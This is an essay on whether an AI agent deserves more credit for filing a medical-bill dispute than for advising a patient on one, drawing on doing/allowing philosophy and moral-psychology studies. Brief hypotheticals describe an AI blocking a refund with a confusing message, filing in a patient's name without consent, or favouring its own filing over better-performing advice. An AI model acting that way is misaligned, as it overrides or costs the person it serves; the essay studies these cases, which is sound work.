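# Should an AI agent get more credit for delivering a benefit than for advising on it?

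## What does it mean to give an AI agent credit for a benefit?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as filing a form or changing code, as well as answering questions. A benefit is direct if the AI produces it by its own action, and facilitated if a person produces it by acting on the AI's advice. Many people think that causing a harm directly is worse than helping someone else cause it, and philosophers and psychologists have argued about that judgment for decades. It is a separate question whether benefits work the same way, so that an AI agent earns more moral credit for completing a useful task than for explaining it to someone.

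Suppose a hospital wrongly charges a patient $1,000, and the patient asks an AI for help. In one version, the AI explains which charge looks wrong and how to dispute it, and the patient writes the letter and calls the billing office twice. In the other, the AI files the dispute itself and answers the hospital's questions. The hospital drops the charge both times, so the patient ends up $1,000 better off either way. Did the second AI do something better than the first, and if so, how much better?

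Both versions have real counterparts. The Miami Herald's *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results* (2026) follows Jackie Davalos, who faced a $22,604 bill for an emergency room visit. Her partner, Walter Kerr, gave the records to the chatbot Claude and used many of its arguments in a letter to the hospital's executives, and the hospital waived the whole bill. The president of a legal aid center who read a summary of the dispute thought Claude had misunderstood the laws it cited, so it is unclear how much its advice contributed to the outcome. The article also mentions Granted Health, an AI company that disputes bills for its customers.

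The $1,000 example fixes the outcome because the two kinds of help would probably not succeed equally often in practice. HSC News' *It's worth challenging that troubling medical bill, study finds* describes a survey of 1,135 US adults in which about one in five had recently received a bill that they disagreed with or could not afford, and 61.5% of those people contacted the billing office. According to the USC Price School's summary of the same survey, three-quarters of those who reached out about a suspected error got a correction. *Disparate patient advocacy when facing unaffordable and problematic medical bills* (Duffy, 2024) reports that people with less education or no insurance were less likely to reach out. Suppose, for illustration, that these rates held for patients advised by an AI. Advice would then recover 0.615 × 0.75 × $1,000, or about $461 on average, and an agent that always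 filed would recover $750. A designer could prefer filing for that reason alone, without accepting the claim in dispute here, that a dollar recovered by the agent counts for more than a dollar recovered by the patient.

### Weight, praise and share

"Credit" has at least three meanings in this question. Credit as weight is how much the $1,000 counts when the AI, or its designer, decides what the AI should do. Credit as praise is how much admiration or approval the AI deserves for what it did. Credit as share is the part of the refund attributable to the AI rather than to the patient or anyone else.

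The two versions of the hospital story differ in the agent's share. The patient who wrote the letter and made the calls did a good part of the work, while the patient with the filing agent did little beyond asking. This difference doesn't determine weight, because a designer can accept that the filing agent was responsible for nearly all of the refund and still build it to treat $1,000 recovered by filing and $1,000 recovered by advising as equally worth having.

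Praise can also vary independently. If the agent had secretly filed the dispute for a patient who wanted to handle it alone, its share of the refund would be the same, but most people would presumably admire it less. If an AI system cannot deserve praise at all, it deserves none in both versions, but the designer still has to choose a weight.

Philosophers have already noticed that how hard a harmful act is to justify can differ from how much blame it deserves. Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh relay an example from Warren Quinn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep ordinary citizens out, since the police more often have a good enough reason to enter. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse. Quinn explains this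 by saying that blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm, and much less on how strong a reason it would have taken to justify the act. By the same logic, someone could hold that an AI should give direct benefits extra weight in its decisions but deserves no extra admiration for them.

An agent can have a share in an outcome without making a difference to whether it occurs. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, imagines ten people pushing a boulder off a hill and killing people below, when any five could have pushed it. Each of the ten contributes to the deaths, although the deaths would have occurred without that person's help. An AI could contribute to a refund in the same way if the hospital was about to catch its own mistake.

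### The asymmetry on the side of harm

The harm-side asymmetry is the claim that a harm done directly is worse than an equal harm facilitated through another person's free choice. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies this claim to an AI. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, even if both did wrong. Anthropic lists several factors that affect how heavily Claude should weigh a possible harm, including whether Claude is the proximate cause, meaning whether it caused the harm itself or assisted a human who did. The list of benefits covers educational, creative, economic, emotional and social value, but not whether Claude provides the benefit itself or assists a human who does.

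Royzman and Baron (2002) found a related tendency in ordinary people. When volunteers compared pairs of actions with equal consequences, they tended to judge the more direct action more wrong. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated two of the original eight scenarios with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 online workers in the United States. They preregistered both studies, filing their plans before collecting data. In one scenario, a man who runs a transplant database wants, against the rules, to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next liver. He can lower that patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper fighting a parasite can poison the animals in which it breeds, which wipes out five species, or poison the parasite itself, which also wipes out five species as a side effect.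 Participants said which option was more wrong, or that the two were equal.

Participants again leaned against the direct option, but less strongly than in 2002. The usual measure is Cohen's d, here the average lean away from "equal" divided by the spread of the answers. The original study had a d of 0.70, but that figure covers all eight of its scenarios, so it is only loosely comparable with the later results. Pooling old and new data, Ziano and colleagues got 0.47 for the transplant case and 0.46 for the zoo case. The new samples alone gave 0.55 and 0.41 in Hong Kong, and only 0.24 and 0.36 in the much larger American group. These averages don't show how many people saw no difference, but the reported mean and standard deviation for the American transplant answers imply that about 55% called the options equal, about 30% thought lowering the one patient's score was worse, and about 15%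 thought the reverse.

Participants rated how far each option involved directness, intent, the appearance of harm, and acting rather than omitting. These ratings correlated with their verdicts at 0.29 to 0.90 when participants cited the factor as a reason, and at −0.20 to 0.29 when they did not. Beliefs about which option was more likely to cause harm also correlated with the verdicts, at 0.14 to 0.50. These correlations do not show that the reasons came before the judgments and produced them.

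A bigger problem with applying these results to AI advice is that neither scenario contains a second person who decides anything. Raising everyone else's score cheats the patient indirectly, but the same man does it all. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) comes closer because it studies harm done through an intermediary. In its first experiment, a drug company either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version rated the company's behavior as more unethical when it raised the price itself (6.85 on a ten-point scale) than when it sold the rights (5.05). People who read both versions judged the sale worse. The same reversal appeared in a case about toxic land and another about a polluting power plant.

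Those cases varied indirectness and the size of the harm together. In the next two experiments, the final price was $9 a pill in every version, and Paharia and colleagues varied what the company knew and controlled. Higher numbers mean the behavior was rated as more unethical.

| What the drug company did | Each version read alone (518 people) | All four read together (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
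| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired the firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read only one version judged the company less harshly whenever another firm stood in between, even if a contract required that firm to charge that price. People who could compare versions were lenient only when the company might not have known what would happen. In a later experiment, people rated the sale more harshly (5.42 against 4.40) if they had first considered that the company might be selling the drug to avoid bad press. Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency is a bias. That conclusion may not apply to indirectness in general, since participants in the replication also saw their options side by side and still modestly preferred the indirect one.

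If the drug-price results are a guide, much of the asymmetry depends on what the first party foresaw and controlled. A patient who asks an AI how to dispute a bill is quite likely to dispute it, so the AI is closer to the company that knew about the price rise than to the one that might not have. Any similar asymmetry in credit for benefits would then be small in such cases. But the experiments cover only harm, and even there they do not measure how much worse direct harm is, since a rating of 7.45 against 5.85 does not make it 27% worse.

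### Why advice is not an omission

Most of the philosophical literature contrasts doing harm with allowing it, and advice doesn't fit neatly into either category. Philippa Foot made finer distinctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. An agent does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping one going, enables harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, and forbears to prevent harm by failing to step in. Foot counted enabling as a kind of allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland count it as a third category because the enabler acts, unlike a bystander, but no complete causal process runs from that action to the harm. Barry includes cases of knowingly giving others the means to do harm, such as selling arms to a regime that uses them against its own population. Advice about a hospital bill has the same structure, but with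 a good outcome. The AI supplies the means, and the refund still depends on what the patient chooses to do. An AI that noticed the wrong charge and didn't mention it would be allowing a harm.

Ordinary speakers seem to recognize enabling as a third category. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports three experiments, with 240 people each, about a cart that rolls downhill and injures Tom. When John removed a rock that would have stopped the cart, and could not have known about Tom, 63% called it enabling, 23% allowing and 13% doing. When John knew, the answers split almost evenly between enabling and doing, with allowing close behind. A different group rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom. Ratings averaged 5.87 when John knowingly removed the rock, near the 6.17 for knowingly pushing the cart and well above the 4.27 for knowingly failing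 to stop it. They averaged 2.50 when he removed the rock in ignorance, about the same as for an ignorant bystander. So people treated a knowing enabler much like a doer and an unknowing one much like someone who only allowed the harm. Compensation has no exact counterpart for benefits, but the pattern is a reason not to treat an adviser's contribution as a mere failure to interfere.

### Three views

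On the symmetry view, a direct benefit earns an agent more credit than an equal facilitated one, just as a direct harm counts more against it than an equal facilitated one. Its defender has a good argument against anyone who accepts the asymmetry for harms, which is that if a harm counts more against an agent because the agent's own action caused it, a benefit caused by its own action must count more in its favor. The argument works only if that is why direct harm is worse. Unruh (2022), in *Doing and allowing good*, distinguishes an "agency view", on which the reason to do good is stronger than the reason to allow it, from an "imposition view", on which the reason not to prevent good is stronger than the reason not to fail to do it. Unruh defends the imposition view, which doesn't support the symmetry view in this way.

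On the equal-weight view, equal benefits earn equal credit however they come about. A defender can say that the patient has the $1,000 back, and the money is worth the same to them whoever sent the letter. One route to this view is to reject the harm-side asymmetry as well. James Rachels rejected a similar asymmetry between killing and letting die. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who comes to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches. Rachels saw no moral difference between them. Another route is to accept the asymmetry for harm but deny that the reasons for it apply to benefits.

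Defenders of the advice-first view think a facilitated benefit can earn more credit because the person keeps the choice, the skill or the achievement. Their best argument is probably that a patient who learned to fight a bill has the $1,000 and also knows how to fight the next one. Anthropic gives this view some support by asking Claude to foster independent thinking over reliance on it, though the company also counts failing to complete legitimate tasks as a drawback. Defenders of equal weight will reply that the skill is another benefit to add to the total, not a reason to count the $1,000 differently. This reply works well against the claim that the $1,000 should count for more, but less well against the claim that the helper deserves more praise, since people may admire a helper precisely for leaving the other person more capable.

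The views conflict only when they are about the same sense of credit. Someone could consistently hold that the filing agent is responsible for a larger share of the refund, that the $1,000 should count equally in both versions, and that the AI that taught the patient deserves more praise.

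## Do the reasons for treating direct harm as worse also apply to direct benefit?

Whether a direct benefit earns extra credit depends on why a direct harm is worse, which philosophers disagree about. *The Morality of Interference* (Munthe 1999) quotes Shelly Kagan, who doubts the usual explanations and challenged their defenders to say "why doing harm is more significant than doing good". Anyone who wants to give extra weight to direct harms but not direct benefits needs an explanation that applies only to harm, while defenders of the symmetry view need one that applies to both.

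| Why direct harm might be worse | What follows for harm | What follows for benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents answer especially for what they do themselves | Direct harm is worse | Direct benefit earns more, if the factor works the same way for good |
| Direct harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim | Direct harm is worse | No bonus, and a mark against direct help without consent |
| Another person's free choice limits a helper's responsibility | The helper is less responsible | The adviser has a smaller share, but an agent under instructions may too |
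| Direct harm is usually easier to foresee and avoid | Direct harm is worse only when it is | Extra credit for foresight or effort, none for directness |
| It is not worse in itself, because victims have no reason to care | No difference in itself | No difference in itself |

### What the agent does itself

The most direct argument for the symmetry view is the agency view from Unruh's *Doing and allowing good*. Its main premise is that whatever moral reason an outcome supplies is stronger when the agent brings about that outcome herself. This premise isn't limited to harm, so it applies equally to the difference between doing and allowing good.

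An agent can allow a benefit as well as produce one. Suppose the hospital is about to correct the $1,000 charge by itself, and the AI could prevent the correction by sending a confusing message. If the AI doesn't send it, the AI allows the refund. If the hospital hasn't noticed the error and the AI files the dispute, the AI produces the benefit itself. On the agency view, the AI has a stronger reason to file the dispute in the second situation than to refrain from sending the message in the first, although $1,000 is at stake in both.

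That verdict is hard to accept. Blocking a refund that is already on its way seems worse than failing to file for one, so the AI seems to have a stronger reason to let a refund through than to file for one. A defender of the agency view can answer that blocking the refund is also something the AI does, so the AI has a strong reason not to do it. But the reason to let the refund through and the reason not to block it look like the same reason, and on the agency view it seems to be weak when described the first way and strong when described the second.

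Samuel Scheffler argues that we cannot avoid giving special importance to what we do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, people who hold themselves to moral requirements must see themselves as regulating their own conduct, which is itself something they do. Scheffler adds that a morality that required only the best use of every causal opportunity would reduce our agency to a mere instrument. But blame is not a mere instrument, since someone can deserve it even when blaming them would do no good.

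Much of this could apply to good conduct too, but it doesn't separate filing from advising. An AI that decides to explain the billing rules, and does so carefully, regulates its own conduct as much as one that files. To get from Scheffler's argument to the symmetry view, one would have to add, and separately defend, the claim that an outcome is less the agent's own when it depends on someone else's choice.

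Byrne (2025), in *Saving and Letting Live*, argues that saving a person differs morally from merely letting them live. Byrne says this explains why people feel a difference between failing to rescue a drowning child and failing to give Oxfam the $4,000 that would let it prevent a child's death. The example is fairly close to filing and advising, because the rescuer pulls the child out while the donor relies on other people to act. However, the rescuer also faces a particular child in immediate danger, and the donor never learns who was helped. The patient with the hospital bill is just as identifiable to the AI that advises as to the AI that files, so even a strong intuition about rescue and donation would transfer only in part.

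The inference from harm to benefit also has a gap. Kagan criticized James Rachels's comparison of the two men and the drowning cousin for assuming that a morally relevant factor must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Frances Kamm similarly holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts. The symmetry view needs a similar assumption to infer that directness makes benefits better from the claim that it makes harms worse. Its defenders can fairly ask why directness should stop mattering when the outcome is good, and the imposition view gives an answer.

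Ingmar Persson has a different complaint about special concern for one's own agency. Discussing people who must choose whether to prevent harm from their own earlier acts, Persson finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone's. This complaint seems stronger for benefits. Someone who refuses to kill one person to prevent several killings can at least say that the refusal protects that person, but an AI has no such defense if it prefers filing for a refund to advising on it because filing makes the refund its own work.

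Kamm suggests that reasons against harming that rest on the victim's moral status arguably apply to a machine as they do to a person, but reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. If the agency view depends on such a point of view, it may give an AI no special reason to favor its own good deeds or avoid its own harms. A designer could still base the AI's aversion to direct harm on what victims can claim. A defender of the agency view might reply that authorship requires only choosing and acting, not an inner life.

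### Intrusion on what belongs to someone else

On the imposition view, doing harm is objectionable because it intrudes on another person. Woollard (2013) defends this view in detail in *If This Is My Body*. In two imagined cases, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital at once. In the first, a boulder is rolling toward Victor, and Bob could block it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. In the second, the boulder is sitting in the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will kill Victor. Most people think that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second.

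Woollard's explanation starts from what it means for something to belong to a person. If a car or a body belongs to you, others may not damage or alter it without your consent, or demand its use whenever that would do more good. These protections can give way to strong enough considerations, but they must have real force. Woollard calls Bob's pushing the boulder a causal imposition, because a causal sequence runs from his action to Victor's body. If morality required Bob to use his car as a barrier, that would be a normative imposition, because Victor's need would intrude on what belongs to Bob. If our bodies really belong to us, we must be protected against both kinds of imposition, and this is possible only if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

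This argument repairs an earlier one by Warren Quinn, who held that your body isn't yours if others may injure you whenever they stand to gain more than you lose. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that other divisions of rights would serve Quinn's purpose just as well, even one between the upper and lower halves of the body. Woollard answers that the division between doing and allowing, unlike one at the waist, matches the difference between intruding on people and leaving them alone. A critic can still deny that anything belongs to us in this sense. Woollard finds that highly implausible, but grants that a full theory would have to explain why our bodies belong to us.

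Whether someone does harm or allows it also depends on who owns the resource involved. Suppose Bob drives away a parked car that stands in the boulder's path. If the car is Bob's, he has merely failed to shield Victor, but if it is Victor's, Bob has harmed him. Likewise, if your accountant is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a poor village and you stop the payment, you allow the villagers to die, whereas you would have killed them if the money had been theirs.

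Such cases help to explain why the imposition view compares preventing good with failing to do good. An AI has a stronger reason not to delete the patient's finished letter to the hospital than it has to offer to write one, because deleting the letter destroys something that belongs to the patient. Filing the dispute neither prevents good nor fails to do good. If the patient has agreed to it, it intrudes on nobody, and the argument gives no reason to count the refund for more because the AI's own action produced it.

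Filing in the patient's name without their agreement, however, may be an imposition, because Woollard's definition of causal imposition covers any effect on what belongs to a person, including a welcome one. The agent uses the patient's records and standing with the hospital. If those belong to the patient, the agent has intruded even if the refund arrives. An AI that only explains the rules leaves the patient to decide what to send. On the imposition view, then, directness never counts in favor of a benefit and sometimes counts against it, although a large enough benefit could justify the intrusion.

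Half of Woollard's argument may not apply to AI systems. Bob is allowed to keep driving partly because the car and the body at stake are his own. An AI presumably has no body or savings to protect, although the company that runs it and the user who pays for it do. Woollard considers the opposite case, in which the victim has no belongings. Destroying a rare tree is usually harder to justify than letting it perish, because a duty to save the tree would intrude on the agent and a duty not to destroy it would not. When an AI acts for a human patient, only the patient has belongings. The patient's protection still makes direct harm hard to justify, but the AI has less excuse than Bob for not helping. This strengthens the case for helping, whether by filing or by advising. Woollard later argues that how the distinction applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that society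 has yet to settle.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill also deny that doing good has the special significance of doing harm, as Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. They worry that almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if we have a strong reason not to do harm, it seems we should do as little as possible. One natural reply is that our actions are just as likely to cause unforeseeable benefits. That reply works only if doing good gets extra weight too, which makes the symmetry view attractive for a reason unrelated to credit. Other replies don't depend on the symmetry view. Unruh, for example, argues that doing harm is harder to justify only when, judged beforehand, it raises someone's risk of harm.

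Someone might object that the refund isn't a benefit, because it only undoes a wrongful charge. Pogge (2011) doubts that allowing a worse result differs from failing to bring about a better one, since anyone who could have improved an outcome and did nothing has done both. The wording can still affect people's judgments. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the cautious plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under the same plan. People might also judge an AI that "recovers $1,000" differently from one that "prevents a $1,000 loss". On the imposition view the wording makes no difference, since the AI could withhold either kind of help without intruding on the patient.

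### From allowing to advising

Unruh's two views concern doing and allowing, but an AI that explains how to dispute a charge does more than allow the refund. Some ways of distinguishing doing from allowing can't separate advice from action. Munthe examines the idea that doing harm means interfering, so that the victim would have fared better if the agent had been absent. By the same test, both AIs interfere for the better, because the patient would have paid the bill without their help. A theory that gives extra credit for interference would give it to both.

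Munthe has a separate reason for denying that interference matters in itself. An act should be compared with the other things the agent could have done, and never having existed isn't one of them. So what would have happened if the agent had never existed can't make the act worse. The AI's options include filing, advising and doing nothing, and both filing and advising lead to the same $1,000.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling as a separate category from doing and allowing. They argue that agents should give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. If the agency view is correct and this ordering carries over to good outcomes, an AI should give up more to file a dispute than to advise on one, and more to advise than to let through a refund already on its way. The gap between filing and advising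 would be only part of the gap between doing and allowing. Even a convincing argument that doing good counts for more than allowing it would therefore support a smaller bonus for filing over advising than for doing over allowing. The bonus for filing would be larger if Philippa Foot is right to count enabling as a kind of allowing.

The imposition view gives a clearer answer. Woollard holds that an effect is not an imposition if it runs through another person's independent will. So if a locksmith teaches a class and a student later robs a homeowner, the student imposes on the homeowner but the locksmith doesn't. This is a reason to treat direct harm as worse, but not to give more credit for direct benefit. The view is probably the best basis for keeping that asymmetry about harm while counting direct and indirect benefits equally. Its weakness is that Woollard leaves open why the other person's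 independent will should matter morally.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, separates two ways behavior can count as harming. It can make a difference to whether someone is harmed, or it can contribute causally to the harm. If benefits have the same two dimensions, filing and advising make the same difference, and any extra credit for filing must come from its causal contribution. Unruh mentions that one could describe this dimension in terms of proximate causes, the notion Anthropic uses, instead of doing and allowing. Unruh also notes that even if causal contribution had no moral relevance, it might help determine who owes compensation. That practical reason for tracking contributions doesn't carry over to benefits, since nobody needs compensation for a refund.

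### The patient's free choice

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), their study of how lawyers and ordinary speakers attribute outcomes to people, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal connection between the first person's conduct and the harm that follows. The moral version of the argument assumes that people who choose freely and knowingly are responsible for what results, and that their choice reduces the responsibility of anyone who contributed earlier. The burglar freely chose to break in, so the locksmith who taught the class is less responsible for the burglary.

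Both premises can also hold when the outcome is good. The patient who reads the AI's advice, decides to dispute the charge and writes the letter has also made a free and informed choice. If the burglar's choice reduces the teacher's responsibility, the patient's choice should reduce the AI's responsibility for the benefit. This is the clearest support for the symmetry view, but it applies only to credit as share and doesn't settle the question of weight.

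Even as a claim about share, it has awkward consequences. Woollard discusses Jonathan Bennett's example of a servant who innocently delivers poisoned food. The poisoner still does the harm, because the sequence runs through the servant's action but not the servant's will. A patient who copies out the AI's letter without understanding it is in a similar position, so the AI should get nearly as much credit as if it had filed the letter itself. An AI that explains the rules well enough for the patient to judge the case independently should get less. That is reasonable for share, since the patient has done more of the thinking. But anyone who used this measure to decide which AI deserves more praise, or how to design one, would reward AIs for leaving patients uninformed.

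The filing agent's share of the credit also looks less secure. Woollard points out that we naturally say Queen Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, although a subordinate chose to carry out the order. Woollard explains this by saying that the subordinate's will was not independent enough, because he killed Mary for the reason that Elizabeth had ordered it. An agent that files a dispute because the patient told it to is in the same position, so by this reasoning the patient got the charge removed through the agent. The subordinate also killed Mary, so the agent presumably keeps some share, but its advantage over the adviser is smaller than it first appeared.

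Whether the AI or the user sends the letter, someone in the hospital's billing office decides to drop the charge, so another person's choice stands between the AI and the refund. If the bill was wrong, the hospital arguably owed the correction and was not really free to refuse. But hospitals sometimes waive correct bills too, and then even an agent that sends the letter itself has only persuaded someone else to confer a benefit. An agent that fixes a fault in its user's code provides a more direct benefit, because the fix doesn't depend on a third party's decision.

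A more basic doubt is that the limit on responsibility for harm may exist to protect useful activities. People can teach chemistry or sell kitchen knives because they don't have to answer for everything their students and customers freely do. Nobody needs the same protection from credit, so if this is why free choices limit responsibility for harm, there is no matching reason to reduce an adviser's credit, and a teacher can share fully in a student's success. Hart and Honoré's principle supports the symmetry view only if the limit instead reflects who is the author of an outcome, in which case it should apply to good outcomes as well.

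### Foresight and effort

Directness might matter only because it usually accompanies something else. Woollard argues in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* that nobody can consider every harmful effect of their behavior, so morality can only require people to respond to harms with some feature that makes them easy to notice. Bennett focused on how hard a harm is to avoid. Avoiding killing people is usually easy, while saving them is often difficult. Bennett thought this explains why killing usually seems worse than letting die, and that the difference disappears when both are equally hard to avoid and everything else is equal.

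Neither explanation implies that directness itself has value when the outcome is good. An AI that explains how to dispute a bill can often foresee the refund about as well as one that files the dispute. If credit depends on difficulty, it isn't obvious which AI deserves more. Filing takes more steps, but helping an anxious patient make a convincing case may take more skill.

On this approach, directness is at most a rule of thumb. Camilla Colombo defends the distinction between doing and allowing in roughly these terms, as a useful way to spot cases where someone is especially responsible for a harm. Colombo thinks it is reliable in standard cases and less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. AI advice may well be unusual in the relevant way, since a single system can give similar advice to many people and its developer can study what they do with it. A developer that knows how often advice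 leads to refunds has little need to use directness as a guide.

### Does the patient have a reason to care?

Joe Carlsmith's *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* considers the problem from the victim's viewpoint. Maria must choose between her life and Wilfred's. In one case she can survive by not rescuing him, and in the other only by running him over. If the distinction between doing and allowing matters in itself, Maria may save herself in the first case but must die in the second. But Wilfred does not mind which way he dies. He objects to losing his life and the people he loves, so he would give up nothing to die in an avalanche that a bystander failed to stop rather than one that a bystander started.

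Carlsmith then imagines that Maria sees Wilfred from a distance and can't tell which case she is in. Her life depends on the answer, and Carlsmith asks who the difference matters to. It doesn't matter to Wilfred, and it is hard to see how it could serve Maria's interests, since it may require her to die. Carlsmith assumes that a distinction with moral weight of its own must reflect something that someone has reason to care about, so if neither of them has such a reason, this distinction has no such weight. Carlsmith leaves open that it might still be justified by its effects, for example as a way of dividing up responsibilities.

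The patient has reason to care about the $1,000, the time it takes, the privacy of the records and the chance to learn something. If all of these are the same, it is hard to name a further reason for wanting the AI to have sent the letter. Extra weight for direct benefits could also leave the patient worse off. Suppose filing works 70% of the time and advice works 80% of the time, so that filing is worth $700 on average and advice $800. An agent with a directness weight of 1.2 for benefits would value filing at $840 (0.70 × $1,000 × 1.2) and would therefore file. The patient would lose $100 on average because of a difference they have no reason to care about.

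McMahan (1993) raises a related worry about proportion in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, finding it hard to believe that how an agent brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. If you refuse to kill one person to save two, one more person dies than if you had killed, and McMahan asks whether how you act on one occasion can really matter more than that person's whole life. Someone who believes in extra credit for direct benefits could accept this as a limit on how much extra credit to give, and let directness decide only between options that would leave the recipient about equally well off.

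Carlsmith's argument cannot support equal weight for benefits alone, because it counts just as much against treating direct harm as worse. Someone who defends treating direct harm as worse has to say that victims have a reason to care how they are harmed. Woollard could say that people have reason to want authority over their own bodies, apart from how well things go for them. Carlsmith anticipates a similar move, that victims have reason to care about being wronged, and replies that it is circular because the wrongness of the act is what needs explaining. The appeal to bodily authority seems less vulnerable to that reply, since people can want such authority before they have settled which acts are wrong. The patient has a similar interest in deciding what goes to the hospital in their name, but their consent satisfies that interest, and the interest gives them no reason to prefer that the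 agent do the writing.

In one respect, benefits may pass Carlsmith's test more easily than harms. People often care who helps them, and a dinner cooked by a friend can mean more than the same dinner from a restaurant. Carlsmith accepts that special relationships can make a moral difference, because they matter to the people in them. Some direct benefits could therefore be more valuable to their recipients, but a billing dispute handled by an AI is an unlikely example. A patient who did care who resolved it might well prefer to win without the agent.

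Defenders of extra credit can also reply that credit need not depend on what recipients care about. This is true of praise. If one clerk cancels the charge by accident and another cancels it after staying late to check the records, the patient is $1,000 better off either way but has good reason to think better of the second clerk. It is also true of share, since an account of who did what can be accurate even if nobody is interested in it.

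The reply is much weaker for credit as weight, because a weight can change what the AI does and therefore what the patient gets. Someone who wants to give direct benefits extra weight should be able to say whose interests that serves. Perhaps agents designed to value finishing tasks themselves would give up less often, and more patients would get their money back. Carlsmith's argument allows for that kind of justification, but the justification depends on whether such agents recover more money.

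## Can an AI system deserve praise at all?

The clerk who stays late to check the records deserves more praise than the one who cancels the charge by accident, because only the first is trying to get the bill right. If an AI can deserve praise for getting the $1,000 charge removed, it must have something that functions like the careful clerk's intentions and concern. Philosophers have usually set stricter requirements of this sort for praise than for blame. Most of these requirements are about what the agent intends and cares about, so they don't correspond exactly to the difference between filing a dispute and explaining how to file one.

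### Intent

According to Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023) in *Moral Bookkeeping*, most philosophers think that people deserve praise for a good outcome only if they intended it, but can deserve blame for a bad outcome they did not intend. They call this view the "mens rea asymmetry", after the legal term for a guilty mind. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while texting is to blame, even though the driver meant no harm. If the same carelessness happens to block a thief's escape, the driver deserves no praise for it.

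The usual justification is based on reasons. Susan Wolf and George Sher hold that a praiseworthy person does the right thing for the right reasons, which involves aiming at something good. According to T. M. Scanlon, a blameworthy person flouts the reasons they have, and a person can ignore a reason without aiming at anything bad. The only possible dissenter Douven and colleagues could think of was J. L. Mackie, who held people responsible for all and only their intentional actions and counted foreseen side effects as intentional. Mackie's examples all involved harm, so it is unclear whether he would have praised anyone for a good side effect.

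A short story about a company chairman has become the standard test of whether ordinary people think this way. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave it to 78 people in a Manhattan park. The chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and also affect the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment, only about profit, and approves it. When the program harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When the program helped the environment, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. This difference is now known as the Knobe effect. Knobe found it again when he gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who knowingly moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire while caring only about taking a hill. Across both stories, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, and praise for the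 help averaged 1.4.

The low praise roughly fits the mens rea asymmetry. The judgments of intent are harder to interpret. Knobe suspected that people call the harm intentional partly because they blame the chairman for it. Hindriks, Douven and Singmann (2016), in *A New Angle on the Knobe Effect*, found that judgments of intent were associated with blame but not with praise. If blame does shape these judgments, people's readiness to say that an AI "meant" to do something is weak evidence of what it intended, especially after something has gone wrong.

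The chairman foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it. Douven and colleagues separated the outcome from the indifference. They added a mayor whose bridge affects local wildlife and a president whose dam affects irrigation in neighboring countries. Each of the 251 people in their analysis read about all three leaders. One leader knew about the side effect and said he didn't care. Another didn't know there would be a side effect, but one occurred. The third expressed indifference, and the story never revealed what the side effect was. For any one reader, the side effects were either all harmful or all helpful. Readers rated each leader from −10 (maximal blame) to +10 (maximal praise).

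| What the story contained | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect that the leader did not foresee | −1.58 | +5.34 |
| A foreseen side effect and indifference to it | −3.34 | +1.58 |
| Indifference only (the same story for both groups) | −3.25 | −3.25 |

People did not follow the mens rea asymmetry. They gave the leaders substantial praise for help the leaders neither intended nor foresaw. Douven and colleagues think that people judge the outcome and the attitude separately and then add the two. For helpful side effects, the sum is 2.09 (5.34 − 3.25), which is close to the observed 1.58. For harmful ones, the fit is looser, since the sum is −4.83 and the observed rating is −3.34. Douven and colleagues found no significant difference between each reader's sum and the same reader's rating of the full story, and the data were 7.8 times as likely if there was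 no difference as if there was one.

Douven and colleagues regard praise for an unforeseen outcome as a bias, which they tentatively attribute to the good feeling that a happy ending produces. Some of the praise may instead have been for the leaders' aims, since the mayor wanted better traffic and the president wanted better irrigation. If the project itself earned about 1.9 points in either version, the side effect moved the rating by about 3.5 points in each direction, so unforeseen good counted no more than unforeseen bad. Even then, the ratings would conflict with the mens rea asymmetry, which holds that a benefit the leader never foresaw shouldn't earn any praise.

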